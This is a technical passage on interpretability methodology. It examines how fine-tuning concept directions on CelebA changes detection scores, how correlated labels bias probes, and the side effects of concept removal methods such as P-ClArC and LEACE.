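The published results are not enough to test the prediction about turning, because Erogullari and colleagues report neither how far each direction turned nor how strongly the network encodes each concept. An analyst with their code could calculate both, using joint regression to estimate encoding strength. The comparison would also have to account for how common each concept is, since a rare concept's direction should turn farther than a common one's even when the network encodes both equally strongly.

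The predicted gains occurred, but the plots can't show whether a gain came from removing interference between separately stored concepts or from turning a concept's direction away from a feature it shares with another concept.

A different experiment shows what happens when the starting point is already good at detection. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, trained classifiers for 26 CelebA attributes. They then trained new ones with extra generated faces, in which the attribute no longer correlated with gender. On CelebA's ordinary test set, average precision fell for all 26 attributes, by 0.95 points on average. (Average precision is a detection score that, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the attribute is.)

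We would expect this if the original classifiers already used gender about as well as the data allowed. However, the generated images had imperfect labels, which would also lower precision. Most of the individual drops were small compared with the error bars on the group averages, so the consistency across 26 attributes is more convincing than any single result.

### How much each concept could borrow

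We can partly test the prediction about losses with published label counts, by treating one label as a detector for another and calculating its AUROC. For example, 61% of the training images labeled "Young" are also labeled "Attractive", compared with 16% of the others. The "Attractive" label alone therefore detects "Young" with an AUROC of (1 + 0.61 − 0.16) / 2, or about 0.73.

The table below does this for six attributes, using overlaps from Zaigrajew and colleagues and each attribute's gender shares from Ramaswamy and colleagues.

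| Attribute | Other label | AUROC of that label alone | Change in AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing necktie | Male | 0.81 | Not among the three named concepts |
| Goatee | Male | 0.81 | Not among the three named concepts |
| Mustache | Male | 0.80 | Not among the three named concepts |
| Young | Attractive | 0.73 | Largest fall |
| Pale skin | Not male | 0.59 | Largest rise |
| Black hair | Male | 0.57 | Smallest change |

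Of the three named concepts, "Young" had the most evidence available from neighbouring concepts and lost the most classification performance, which fits the prediction. "Pale Skin" had much less of this evidence, so removing its neighbours' signals would reduce its performance only slightly.

Correlations between labels don't fully explain which concepts lose the most AUROC. "Male" predicts neckties, goatees and mustaches better than "Attractive" predicts "Young", yet none of those three lost the most, probably because each has a distinctive visible feature. A network that responds to a dark patch above the lip can still detect a mustache after the mustache direction has lost its "Male" component. Youth has no such feature, so the "Young" direction may have to depend more on other attributes.

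The published overlaps cover only some pairs of labels, and several labels together can predict an attribute better than one. For instance, another label probably predicts "Black Hair" better than "Male" does. If no one had both black and brown hair, the absence of "Brown Hair" alone would detect "Black Hair" with an AUROC of 0.63. The measured AUROC for "Black Hair" still hardly changed, possibly because the network's task was to recognise blond hair, which would give it a strong signal for dark hair too.

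### Is "Young" a weak concept?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found independent evidence that "Young" is hard for a network to learn. For each of several pairs of attributes, they trained a classifier on images that had both attributes or neither, so it could succeed by recognising either one. They then used a balanced set to see which attribute it had learned better. They repeated the test with training images that had exactly one of the two attributes.

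Ramaswamy and colleagues found gender easier to learn than 17 of the 19 other attributes, all except eyeglasses and hats, and "Young" easier than only 4 of 19. The pattern for "Young" would pick up the most gender signal when gender is strongly encoded and age weakly encoded. But they trained a different network, ResNet-50, to recognise the attributes themselves, so ease of learning there is only a rough guide to how strongly a VGG16 trained on blond hair encodes age.

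Their fairness results also suggest that classifiers borrow mainly from easy attributes to predict hard ones. They measured the difference between men and women in how often a classifier missed an attribute that was present. Adding the balanced images reduced this difference by 3.2 percentage points for attributes harder to learn than gender, but by only 0.8 points for easier ones. The average for easier attributes covers only two attributes, so this is weak support.

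"Young" may also have lost AUROC because the 40 CelebA concepts include some signs of age, such as gray hair, receding hairlines and bags under the eyes. People judge age partly by these signs, so making "Young" orthogonal to all of them would remove legitimate parts of the concept, much as separating "goatee" from "beard" would. In that case, the lower AUROC would reflect a worse direction rather than the removal of evidence from concepts that merely correlate with age.

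The label "Young" is also applied differently to men and women. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that men labeled "Young" look much older than women with the same label, and classified the attribute as gender-dependent. So among people who look equally old, a man is more likely to have the label. But women make up a larger share of the young group, so maleness counts as evidence against youth in the pattern for "Young". Removing "Male" from the direction should correct some of the resulting mistakes and raise AUROC, yet AUROC fell. Either maleness was still useful evidence on balance, or the loss came from separating "Young" from other concepts.

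There may also be no single direction that describes "Young" well. When Ramaswamy and colleagues let the boundary for an attribute differ between men and women, the gap in missed attributes fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points for gender-dependent attributes. For gender-independent ones, such as "Black Hair", it fell only from 13.9 to 13.1. The error bars are about ±4 points, but a larger drop for gender-dependent attributes is what we would expect if youth moved men's and women's activations differently.

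### Why "Pale Skin" might gain

"Pale Skin" looks like a weak concept with strong but uninformative neighbours. About 24% of pale faces in the training set have the label "Male", compared with 43% of the others. This 19-point difference means the pattern for "Pale Skin" contains some of the gender direction with a negative sign. In the earlier example with strengths of 3 and 0.4, a correlation of 0.19 would be low enough for fine-tuning to raise AUROC. But those strengths are illustrative, and no one has published the real ones for this network.

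The "pale skin" label is also unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through examples, often disagreed with the labels, and could not tell faces with "pale skin" from faces without it. They classed the attribute as "inconsistently labeled" and warned that classifiers for such attributes may behave erratically.

Random labelling errors shorten a concept's pattern vector but don't change its direction. For example, if annotators wrongly flip 20% of the labels for an evenly split concept, the difference between the two group averages shrinks to 60% of its original length. The loss penalizes the distance a vector moves, so turning a short vector adds a smaller penalty than turning a long one by the same angle. "Pale Skin" is also rare, appearing in 4.3% of the training images, which further reduces the penalty for turning its vector.

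Labeling errors that correlate with a visible property of the photograph are a bigger problem. If annotators often chose "pale" for brightly lit faces, the direction would include brightness. CelebA has no label for lighting, so the orthogonality penalty couldn't remove brightness from the direction, and keeping it would raise AUROC. A higher AUROC for "Pale Skin" means only that the direction's scores agree better with these labels.

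The three attributes rank differently in the retrained classifiers of Ramaswamy and colleagues, where average precision fell by 1.90 points for "Pale Skin", 1.00 for "Black Hair" and 0.24 for "Young". The drop for "Young" is small partly because the attribute is so common that even random scores have an average precision of about 0.78, which leaves less room for change. Ramaswamy and colleagues also removed only the correlation with gender, whereas Erogullari and colleagues separated all 40 concepts. Whether an attribute gains or loses performance can therefore depend on the starting classifier, the metric, and which concepts are separated from the attribute.

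The three named concepts are also extremes chosen from 40 results for one network. CelebA's test set has 840 pale faces, so an AUROC of 0.75 for "Pale Skin" would have a standard error of about 0.01. The standard error of a change in AUROC measured on the same images is smaller, but Erogullari and colleagues don't give error bars for individual concepts. Repeating the fine-tuning on fresh samples of images and on ResNet18 would show whether "Young" and "Pale Skin" reliably rank at opposite ends.

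## Testing what a change in classification score means

After fine-tuning, AUROC fell for "Young" and rose for "Pale Skin", but we can't tell from these changes alone whether the new directions describe their concepts better. Only the analyst's vectors changed, so a new probe trained on the same layer would detect "Young" as well as before. A higher score could mean that the vector now has less interference, includes more evidence from a correlated concept, or is less aligned with a feature that belongs to the concept.

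### What a classification score establishes

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept in its predictions, and how it represents correlated concepts. A probe's high score on new images answers only the first question. It shows that the concept can be read from the layer, but later layers may not use it.

The usual test of whether a network uses a concept is Kim and colleagues' score, the fraction of images for which a small step along the concept's direction raises the output. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this score can stay unstable no matter how many images are used to compute the direction. To fix this, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace each image's yes-or-no result with a smooth value between 0 and 1, so that an effect near zero counts as about one half. They also advise computing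 one direction from all the available images, instead of the usual averaging over several directions computed from smaller samples.

Neither test shows that a direction is right. If the network relies on "Male" and the mustache direction contains a lot of "Male", a step along the mustache direction will change the output even if mustaches have no effect. AUROC doesn't show this either, since it can rise while a direction gets less faithful, as in the example of two kinds of facial hair.

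### Irrelevant concepts that look important

No one knows a concept's true importance in real photographs, so it is hard to measure how much correlated data inflates its score. Rane and colleagues therefore first tested their method, ICON, on synthetic images. A simulator drew small pictures from 16 visual attributes, and the researchers controlled how these attributes related to 100 concepts and to the outcome that the networks had to predict. Only 15 of the concepts affected the pictures. Another 60 had a true importance of zero but correlated with one of those 15, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave every method the same 500 test images and 30 concepts for each.

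As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. ICON still misallocated 22% of the total importance in the next-to-last layer, while the best alternative misallocated 39%.

Regression on all the concepts together was also robust to the correlation, but it was noisier than ICON. Even at zero correlation, it gave irrelevant concepts 3 to 7 times as much importance as ICON did. One regression score needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy with about 250. CelebA has plenty of images, but an analyst who has only a few hundred and uses joint regression instead of the orthogonality penalty should expect noisy results.

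The researchers then trained ten skin-lesion classifiers with artificial microscope-lens marks in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. Across these classifiers, the importance ICON gave the marks in the network's output rose from about 0% to 43%. For the network trained without the marks, ICON's score stayed below 1%, while the linear probe's score reached 12%. A second test used a timestamp that appeared in no training set but correlated with the microscope marks in the test images. ICON again stayed below 1%, while pattern directions gave the timestamp about 9%, more than the 5.6% it would get from an equal split among the 18 concepts and classes.

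These skin-lesion tests assume that an artifact missing from training has no importance in the last two layers. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a network can react to an artifact it has never seen, for instance one that hides part of the lesion.

A brain-scan experiment gives more direct support. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers, and it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The probe had also ranked sex highly, but alongside several health-related concepts, so its results were less useful for deciding what to test.

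### How ICON divides the variance

ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others are taken into account. It works as follows:

1. Put the labels for all the concepts and for the network's task in one table. Rescale each label and each coordinate of the activations to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of labels and the weighted sum of activation coordinates that have the largest covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
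3. Subtract what this pair of sums explains, and look for the next pair in what remains. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. For each pair, calculate the share of the layer's variance that the labels explain.
5. Divide that share among the labels. Starting with the label that has the largest weight, add them to a regression one at a time, and credit each label only with the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.
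6. Add up each label's credit over all the pairs, and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

Step 5 gives any variance that two concepts share to the stronger one. Suppose a network's output is t_A + 0.8·t_B, the labels correlate at 0.6, and the table contains only these two labels. A goes first and gets 84% of the variance, which leaves 16% for B. If A and B were set independently, A would account for 61% of the variance and B for 39%. Near a tie, the slightly stronger concept gets about 80%, so a small change in the network could reverse the ranking.

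Rane and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false positives, since the data can't show which concept the shared variance belongs to. But the rule can make ICON miss a concept that matters. On CelebA, "Mustache" could lose most of the variance it shares with "Male" even if the network responds to both. A low ICON score is therefore only weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter to the network when that concept is correlated with another strong one.

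The unexplained share is also large, at about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-lesion networks. Some of this variance may come from concepts missing from the table and some from concepts that the network stores nonlinearly, but ICON can't separate the two.

ICON measures the layer, not the analyst's vectors, so it would give the same result before and after fine-tuning. It can't show whether the new "Young" direction is better, but it could show which other concepts take up enough of the layer for the old direction to have included some of their signal.

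### A perfect probe can point the wrong way

It is natural to think that a probe borrows from other concepts only when this improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A small example shows how. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for neckties and one for maleness, and we train a linear SVM on four photographs:

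| Photograph | Necktie coordinate | Maleness coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Man, faint necktie | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, bold necktie | 3 | −1 |
| Woman, something like a necktie | −1 | −1 |
| Man, clearly no necktie | −3 | 1 |

The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) both separate the neckties perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. With (1, 0), the closest photographs are a distance of 1 from the boundary, while with (1, 1), every photograph is 1.41 from it. Training an SVM with a negligible penalty maximizes the margin, so it produces (1, 1), which is 45° away from the true necktie direction.

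Balancing the labels wouldn't have helped because each group already contains one man and one woman. Maleness is informative only for the two photographs that are hard to classify, and those two determine the SVM's boundary. The difference of means gives the correct direction here because it averages over all the photographs.

Kumar and colleagues also used such probes to remove a concept from text classifiers that did not rely on it, so the removal should have had no effect. They repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and deleted the direction it found. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

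Their proof assumes a frozen representation and a classifier that maximizes the margin, but the experiments didn't require the second assumption. In later work on images, Zaigrajew and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion, that standard classification metrics are also poor proxies for the damage that removal causes.

### Control tasks

Another way to interpret a probe's score is to compare it with the score on a meaningless task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing which label went with each word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control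 task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored almost the same on the real task (97.3%) but much higher on the control task (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. Its probe scored 74.48% on such a task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested it was selective. The objection is reasonable because a layer that identifies each word contains all the information that Hewitt and Liang's control task requires.

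Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. A newer version is more useful for correlated concepts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's intermediate states would help it recover an answer. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

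The same idea would work for faces. Shuffling the "Necktie" labels among the men, and separately among the women, would give labels that have no connection to neckties beyond gender but correlate with "Male" exactly as the real ones do. Gender alone would predict these labels with an AUROC of 0.81. A necktie direction with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore be only 0.09 better than a perfect gender detector, though 0.40 better than chance.

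### Labels that depend on the annotator

All these scores rely on CelebA's labels being correct. That is a mostly safe assumption for "Eyeglasses", but "Attractive" and "Oval Face" depend on an annotator's judgement. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that even researchers who look through the examples may be unable to tell what a label such as "Pale Skin" means.

Random labeling errors make real changes look smaller. If they flip 20% of the labels for an attribute that half the faces have, a direction that ranks every face correctly gets an AUROC of 0.80, and a true improvement of 0.05 appears as 0.03. An analyst can estimate the error rate by asking two people to label a few hundred faces independently. If each person mislabels 20% of the faces at random, they will agree on about 68%.

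Label errors that correlate with another attribute are worse, because they can reverse the result. If annotators tend to miss neckties on women, a direction that correctly detects those neckties will get a lower AUROC, so removing "Male" from the direction could look harmful when it is an improvement. Two new annotators might both make the same mistake, so comparing their labels with CelebA's separately for men and women also helps.

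It isn't clear what a correct label for "Attractive" would be. If annotators prefer young faces, youth is part of what the label measures. Removing "Young" from the direction would then change the concept, much as removing "beard" would change "goatee". The analyst has to decide what the direction should represent before judging whether the change in AUROC is good or bad.

### A protocol for before-and-after comparisons

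The following steps make a change in AUROC easier to interpret.

1. *Use held-out data.* Calculate the directions on one set of images, choose α and the stopping point on a second, and report results on a third. Keep all photographs of the same person in one set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, and that having few images that break those correlations makes the choice of settings unreliable.

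2. *Compare a correlated and a balanced test set.* Make them the same size and match them on everything else that might matter. Rane and colleagues did this for a network that predicts age from brain scans. They drew one set of people in which a concept no longer correlated with age, and a control set with the natural correlation and the same age distribution.

3. *Calculate AUROC within subgroups.* For example, test the necktie direction on men only, where "Male" can't help. In the two-concept model with equal strengths, this AUROC rises from 0.887 to 0.921 after fine-tuning, even though it falls on the correlated test set. Other concepts, such as age or hair length, may still correlate with neckties among men.

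4. *Repeat the whole procedure.* A new random seed may change little, because the patterns give the same starting point every time, so draw a fresh sample of images for each run. Then calculate an interval for the difference between the old and new AUROC by resampling the test images and scoring both vectors on each resample.

5. *Check subjective labels* before interpreting their results, and report them separately from attributes that people can agree on.

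6. *Report the worst concept beside the mean.* If one of 40 concepts loses 0.20 and the others don't change, the mean falls by only 0.005. However, the worst result is partly bad luck. If each change has a standard error of 0.01 and nothing really changed, we would still expect the worst of 40 independent results to be a drop of about 0.02. To correct for this, find the worst concept on half of the test images and measure its loss on the other half.

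Comparing the two test sets then narrows down the explanation:

| Correlated test set | Balanced test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The old direction used the correlated concept as evidence |
| Falls | Falls | The new direction has lost some of the concept's own signal |
| Rises | Rises | The old direction contained interference |
| Rises | Falls | The new direction uses more of the correlated concept |

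Even a gain on both test sets doesn't show that the new direction is better for steering, because a filter often detects a concept better than a pattern does. To judge which is better for steering, the analyst should also compare both vectors with a direction estimated from balanced data.

### Too few women with mustaches

A balanced test needs images of every combination of concepts, and some combinations are very rare in CelebA. The table lists the estimated number of such images in a test set of 20,000, about the size of CelebA's, based on the rates in the training set's labels.

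| Attribute | Training images with it but without "Male" | Expected in 20,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 3 | 0.4 |
| Goatee | 10 | 1.2 |
| Necktie | 29 | 3.6 |
| Eyeglasses | 2,200 | 270 |

The test set may well contain no women with mustaches, in which case a balanced test is impossible. Suppose an analyst sets aside the three mustached women in the training set for testing. In a balanced set, half of the weight for mustached faces goes to women, so each of these three photographs carries a sixth of it. If a new direction ranks one of them last instead of first, AUROC falls by 0.17, far more than most of the changes we want to measure. The three photographs may also be mislabelled. About 95,000 training images lack the label "Male", so an error rate of one in 30,000 would be enough to produce all three. Copying or reweighting the photographs would make the set look balanced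 without adding any information.

Neckties are only slightly better. When images without the attribute far outnumber those with it, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error of roughly 0.15/√n within a subgroup, where n is the number of images with the attribute. With three or four women in neckties, the standard error is about 0.08. For eyeglasses it is about 0.01, so a balanced test is feasible.

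Rane and colleagues, working with brain scans, also could not construct the uncorrelated test set for two of the eight concepts they wanted to check. They could not do it for employment status, for example, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

Testing on men alone avoids the rare combination. A test set of 20,000 should include about 8,400 men, of whom roughly 1,500 wear neckties and 800 have mustaches. This lowers the standard error to about 0.005, which is precise enough to show whether a direction detects neckties without using "Male". Testing on men doesn't show whether the direction would also work for women, which would require new photographs.

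## Side effects on other concepts and on the model's task

Analysts use concept directions to detect concepts, which does not affect the network, and to edit activations. An edit that adds or removes the intended concept can also change other concepts or make the network worse at its task.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Write a for an activation and v for a concept direction of length 1. To add the concept, choose a step size c and compute

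a′ = a + c·v

A negative c removes the concept. The other way to remove it is to project it out:

a′ = a − (v·a)·v

This sets the component along v to zero, which may not be a typical value for an image without the concept. P-ClArC, the removal method that Erogullari and colleagues use, instead sets it to the average for such images. If z is their mean activation, the formula becomes

a′ = a − (v·(a − z))·v

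Adding c·v to an image's activation a changes its score for a second concept, with unit-length direction w, by c(w·v), which is the same for every image. Projecting v out changes the score by −(v·a)(w·v), so the change is larger for images with more of the first concept. The effect on the network's predictions depends instead on the overlap between v and the network's own readout vector for the second concept.

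In the two-concept model with a label correlation of 0.6 and a noise standard deviation of 1, let the network's task be to recognise B. It does so by checking whether the component along u_B is positive, which gives the right answer for 84.1% of images. Someone then removes A in one of three ways:

| Removal of A | Accuracy on B, images without A | Accuracy on B, images with A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% |
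| Pattern of A, set to zero | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Pattern of A, set to the average without A | 83.1% | 48.5% |
| True direction u_A | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The pattern of A is u_A + 0.6·u_B, so removing it also removes some of B. With P-ClArC's reference point, images without A stay roughly in place, and the network's accuracy on them hardly changes. But images with A move towards the typical image without A, which usually also lacks B. The network then misses B in 64% of the images that have both concepts.

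### Inserting a necktie

Erogullari and colleagues tested addition on a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator trained on CelebA. The model encodes a face's high-level content as one list of numbers and its fine random detail separately, and a decoder turns both back into a photograph. They computed concept directions for the high-level code, moved faces along the "Wearing Necktie" direction by several step sizes, and decoded the results. Both the original pattern and the orthogonalized direction added a necktie. The original pattern also added a mustache and eyeglasses, which the orthogonalized direction largely avoided.

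The evidence is a set of example pictures. Nobody counted how often the extra attributes appeared, so we can't say how much the side effects shrank. Running an attribute classifier on a few hundred edited faces would measure the reduction.

A shared association with gender doesn't fully explain the extra attributes. In the idealised network from the first section, the necktie pattern has a "Male" share of 0.62. About 10% of men in the training set have a mustache, and almost no women do. If men in neckties have mustaches as often as other men, the pattern's mustache share is only 0.62 × 0.10, or 0.06. The share for eyeglasses, which 12% of men and 2% of women wear, is also 0.06. Adding a necktie should make a face more masculine but move it only 6% of the way toward having a mustache or glasses.

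Both appeared anyway, so part of this calculation doesn't hold for the generator. Men in neckties may be older and wear glasses more often, or the generator may store mustaches partly along the same direction as maleness. The steps may also have been several times larger than the normal difference between faces with and without neckties.

### Removing a planted timestamp

To create a shortcut for the removal test, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. To entangle the timestamp with another concept, they put a white box on 50% of photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They computed directions for the timestamp, the box and the 40 CelebA attributes, fine-tuned a copy of these directions with α = 1 and β = 100, and removed the timestamp with P-ClArC.

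Without removal, the network did poorly when every test photograph had a timestamp, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Removing the original pattern helped slightly on those photographs but significantly lowered accuracy on clean ones. When the orthogonalized direction was removed instead, the network performed well on both sets. The accuracies appear only in a bar chart.

The loss on clean photographs probably had little to do with the box, since the clean test set contains no boxes. About 15% of CelebA's training photographs show blond hair, so with these settings 93% of timestamped photographs do, compared with 10% of the rest. If the network stores everything separately and equally strongly, the timestamp pattern therefore has a "Blond Hair" share of about 0.84, about twice the box's share of 0.40. Removing this pattern also removes much of the signal the network needs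 for its task. Orthogonalization could correct this because "Blond Hair" was among the concepts.

Computing the direction from images of a single class, which Delzer and Bender say is usually necessary for P-ClArC, is a simpler precaution that might also have worked. Of the blond photographs, 40% have a timestamp, so there are plenty with and without one, and using only these photographs reduces the "Blond Hair" share to zero without any penalty. The box would still be entangled with the timestamp. The baseline in this test was the ordinary Pattern-CAV, which uses images of all classes, so the test doesn't show whether orthogonalization is better than computing the direction within one class.

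Delzer and Bender also point out that P-ClArC edits every image, including those without the shortcut. It preserves accuracy on clean images only if the shortcut and the task's own features are roughly orthogonal. It also can't treat classes differently, even though a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

### What the heatmaps explain

Erogullari and colleagues traced concept scores back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. At each step, this method divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.

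The heatmap for the original timestamp pattern also highlighted the white box. The heatmap for the orthogonalized direction concentrated on the timestamp, with a larger percentage of the relevance inside its area. This suggests that the new direction describes the timestamp more specifically.

However, they also interpret the negative relevance between neckties and blond hair to mean that the model uses one concept as evidence against the other. The heatmaps can't show this, because they start from the analyst's score instead of the network's output. Fine-tuning the directions changes the heatmap but not the network's predictions.

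### Collateral damage on CelebA

Removing a concept from an image that lacks it should ideally change nothing. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore define *collateral damage* as the loss of task accuracy on images without the concept. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise men from DINOv2 activations, they project out the directions of the other 39 attributes one at a time and average the absolute changes in accuracy. The table also gives MS, the largest cosine between an attribute's direction and any other direction on the list.

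| Estimator | MS | Collateral damage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| AurA | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Difference of means, Pattern-CAV | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| SAE-AurA | 1.00 | 0.01 |

AurA, which weights each coordinate of the activation by how well that coordinate alone detects the concept, has about the same MS as difference of means but causes a twenty-fifth of the damage. SAE-AurA causes the least damage of all even though its directions for different concepts are almost identical, so low overlap is not necessary for low damage.

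MS measures how similar the concept directions are to each other, but damage depends on how they relate to the classifier. If the classifier is linear with weight vector g, projecting out v changes its output by −(v·a)(g·v). Even 39 identical directions would cause no damage if they were all orthogonal to g. But many CelebA patterns contain a lot of "Male", the concept this classifier has to recognise.

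Low damage can also mean that the edit did almost nothing. Suppose every image has the same component of 10 along a direction s, and a concept shifts activations by ±1 along an orthogonal direction u. Let v be 0.995·s + 0.1·u. Two concept directions of this form have a cosine of 0.99, and v still ranks images correctly. But projecting out v shrinks the gap along u between images with and without the concept from 2 to only 1.98. This could explain the SAE-AurA results, but CelebA has no pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, so the benchmark can't test whether the edit removed the concept.

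The error bars on the 15.3-point average imply a standard deviation of about 15 points between attributes, so removing some attributes must have done far more damage than removing others. Some of the damage may come from the projection formula, which sets the component along v to zero. In the two-concept model, switching to P-ClArC's reference point reduced the damage on images without A from 15 points to 1, but increased it on images with A.

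The orthogonality penalty isn't among the methods in the benchmark's main table. Applying it to these 39 attributes might not prevent the damage, because the list leaves out "Male", just as the earlier omitted-variable example left out gender. In the timestamp test, by contrast, the list included the task's concept.

### Zero damage with incomplete removal

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether removal works by overlaying transparent text on ordinary photographs, which gave them pairs of images that differ only in the watermark. They put the word "husky" on pictures of cats in one test and "church" on pictures of goldfish in another. The text did not affect DINOv2, so they used SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The watermarks lowered SigLIP's accuracy by 16 points on cats and 12 on goldfish.

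*Steering disparity* is the fraction of this loss that remains after removal:

(clean accuracy − watermarked accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − watermarked accuracy before removal)

A value of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means that removal didn't help.

| Estimator | Cats: damage | Cats: disparity | Goldfish: damage | Goldfish: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
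| SAE-AurA | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The SVM direction did no damage to clean images but recovered only 31% of the lost accuracy on goldfish. Difference of means, which did much damage on CelebA, recovered most of the lost accuracy. The training images probably explain the reversal. Here every training image appeared both with and without a watermark, so no other concept could correlate with the watermark, and the difference of means was the average shift that the watermark caused.

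LAT, which finds the main axis shared by the differences within pairs, recovered the most accuracy but was a poor detector. On cats, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.51, compared with 0.89 for the SVM. However, each class has only 50 test photographs, so the 12-point loss on goldfish is just six photographs.

Another test used image noise or blur as the concept. Most directions detected these corruptions perfectly, but removing the directions recovered little of the lost accuracy. Disparities were about 0.8 to 1.1 for every method except LAT, which reduced accuracy further. Noise and blur destroy detail in the photograph that subtracting a vector can't restore.

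### Erasing a concept for every linear classifier

Removing u_A in the two-concept model did not reduce accuracy, but A can still be detected from the component along u_B, with an AUROC of 0.75, because the labels correlate. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop a network from using a timestamp. Someone who wants to keep a hiring model from using gender may need a stronger result called *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

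The repeated removal that Kumar and colleagues tested on text classifiers is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020. It trains a probe to detect the concept, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats until a new probe fails. INLP guarantees only that failure, which can take many rounds to reach because a probe's filter direction usually differs from the difference between the averages.

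In the earlier lighting example, where only the first output responds to mustaches, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Projecting out the filter leaves the sum of the outputs, which still detects mustaches. INLP then has to remove a second direction, which deletes the lighting information too. Projecting out the pattern removes the mustache in one step and leaves the second output unchanged.

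The side effects can be large in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removed only 17 dimensions. Zaigrajew and colleagues left INLP out of their benchmark partly because it requires choosing the number of rounds for each concept and task.

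LEACE guarantees linear guardedness with the smallest possible edit, measured by average squared distance. For a single yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

a′ = a − (f·(a − m))·p

where m is the mean of all activations, p is the pattern, and f is the least-squares filter, scaled so that f·p = 1. The filter measures how much of the concept an image has, and LEACE subtracts that amount of the pattern. In the lighting example, the filter computes the first output minus the second, which is the mustache signal alone. After LEACE subtracts it from the first output, both outputs contain exactly the lighting.

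When labels correlate, enforcing LEACE's guarantee still reduces accuracy on the other concept. In the two-concept model, LEACE lowers accuracy on B to 69.0%, the same as projecting out the pattern, because it must remove any trace of B that predicts A. Fitting LEACE on balanced data avoids this loss, but then the guarantee doesn't cover correlated data, where B still predicts A.

Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how differently it recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gender gap to 0.158. The gap can rise again because LEACE equalizes the average representations of all men and all women, but the averages within a profession can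 still differ.

LEACE also needs enough images to estimate how all the coordinates vary together. Zaigrajew and colleagues excluded it partly because they had about 1,000 images per concept for 768 coordinates. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the concept to erase is a vector whose covariance with the representation is an invertible matrix. The only edit that satisfies LEACE's condition then sets the entire representation to zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

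### Preserving the task while erasing a concept

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. Its method finds the smallest edit that both guards the concept and leaves the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. The paper calls this method SPLICE, but later work, including *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), calls it SPLINCE. With yes-or-no labels, the edit sends the concept's pattern to zero and leaves the task's pattern unchanged, which is impossible if the two patterns are parallel.

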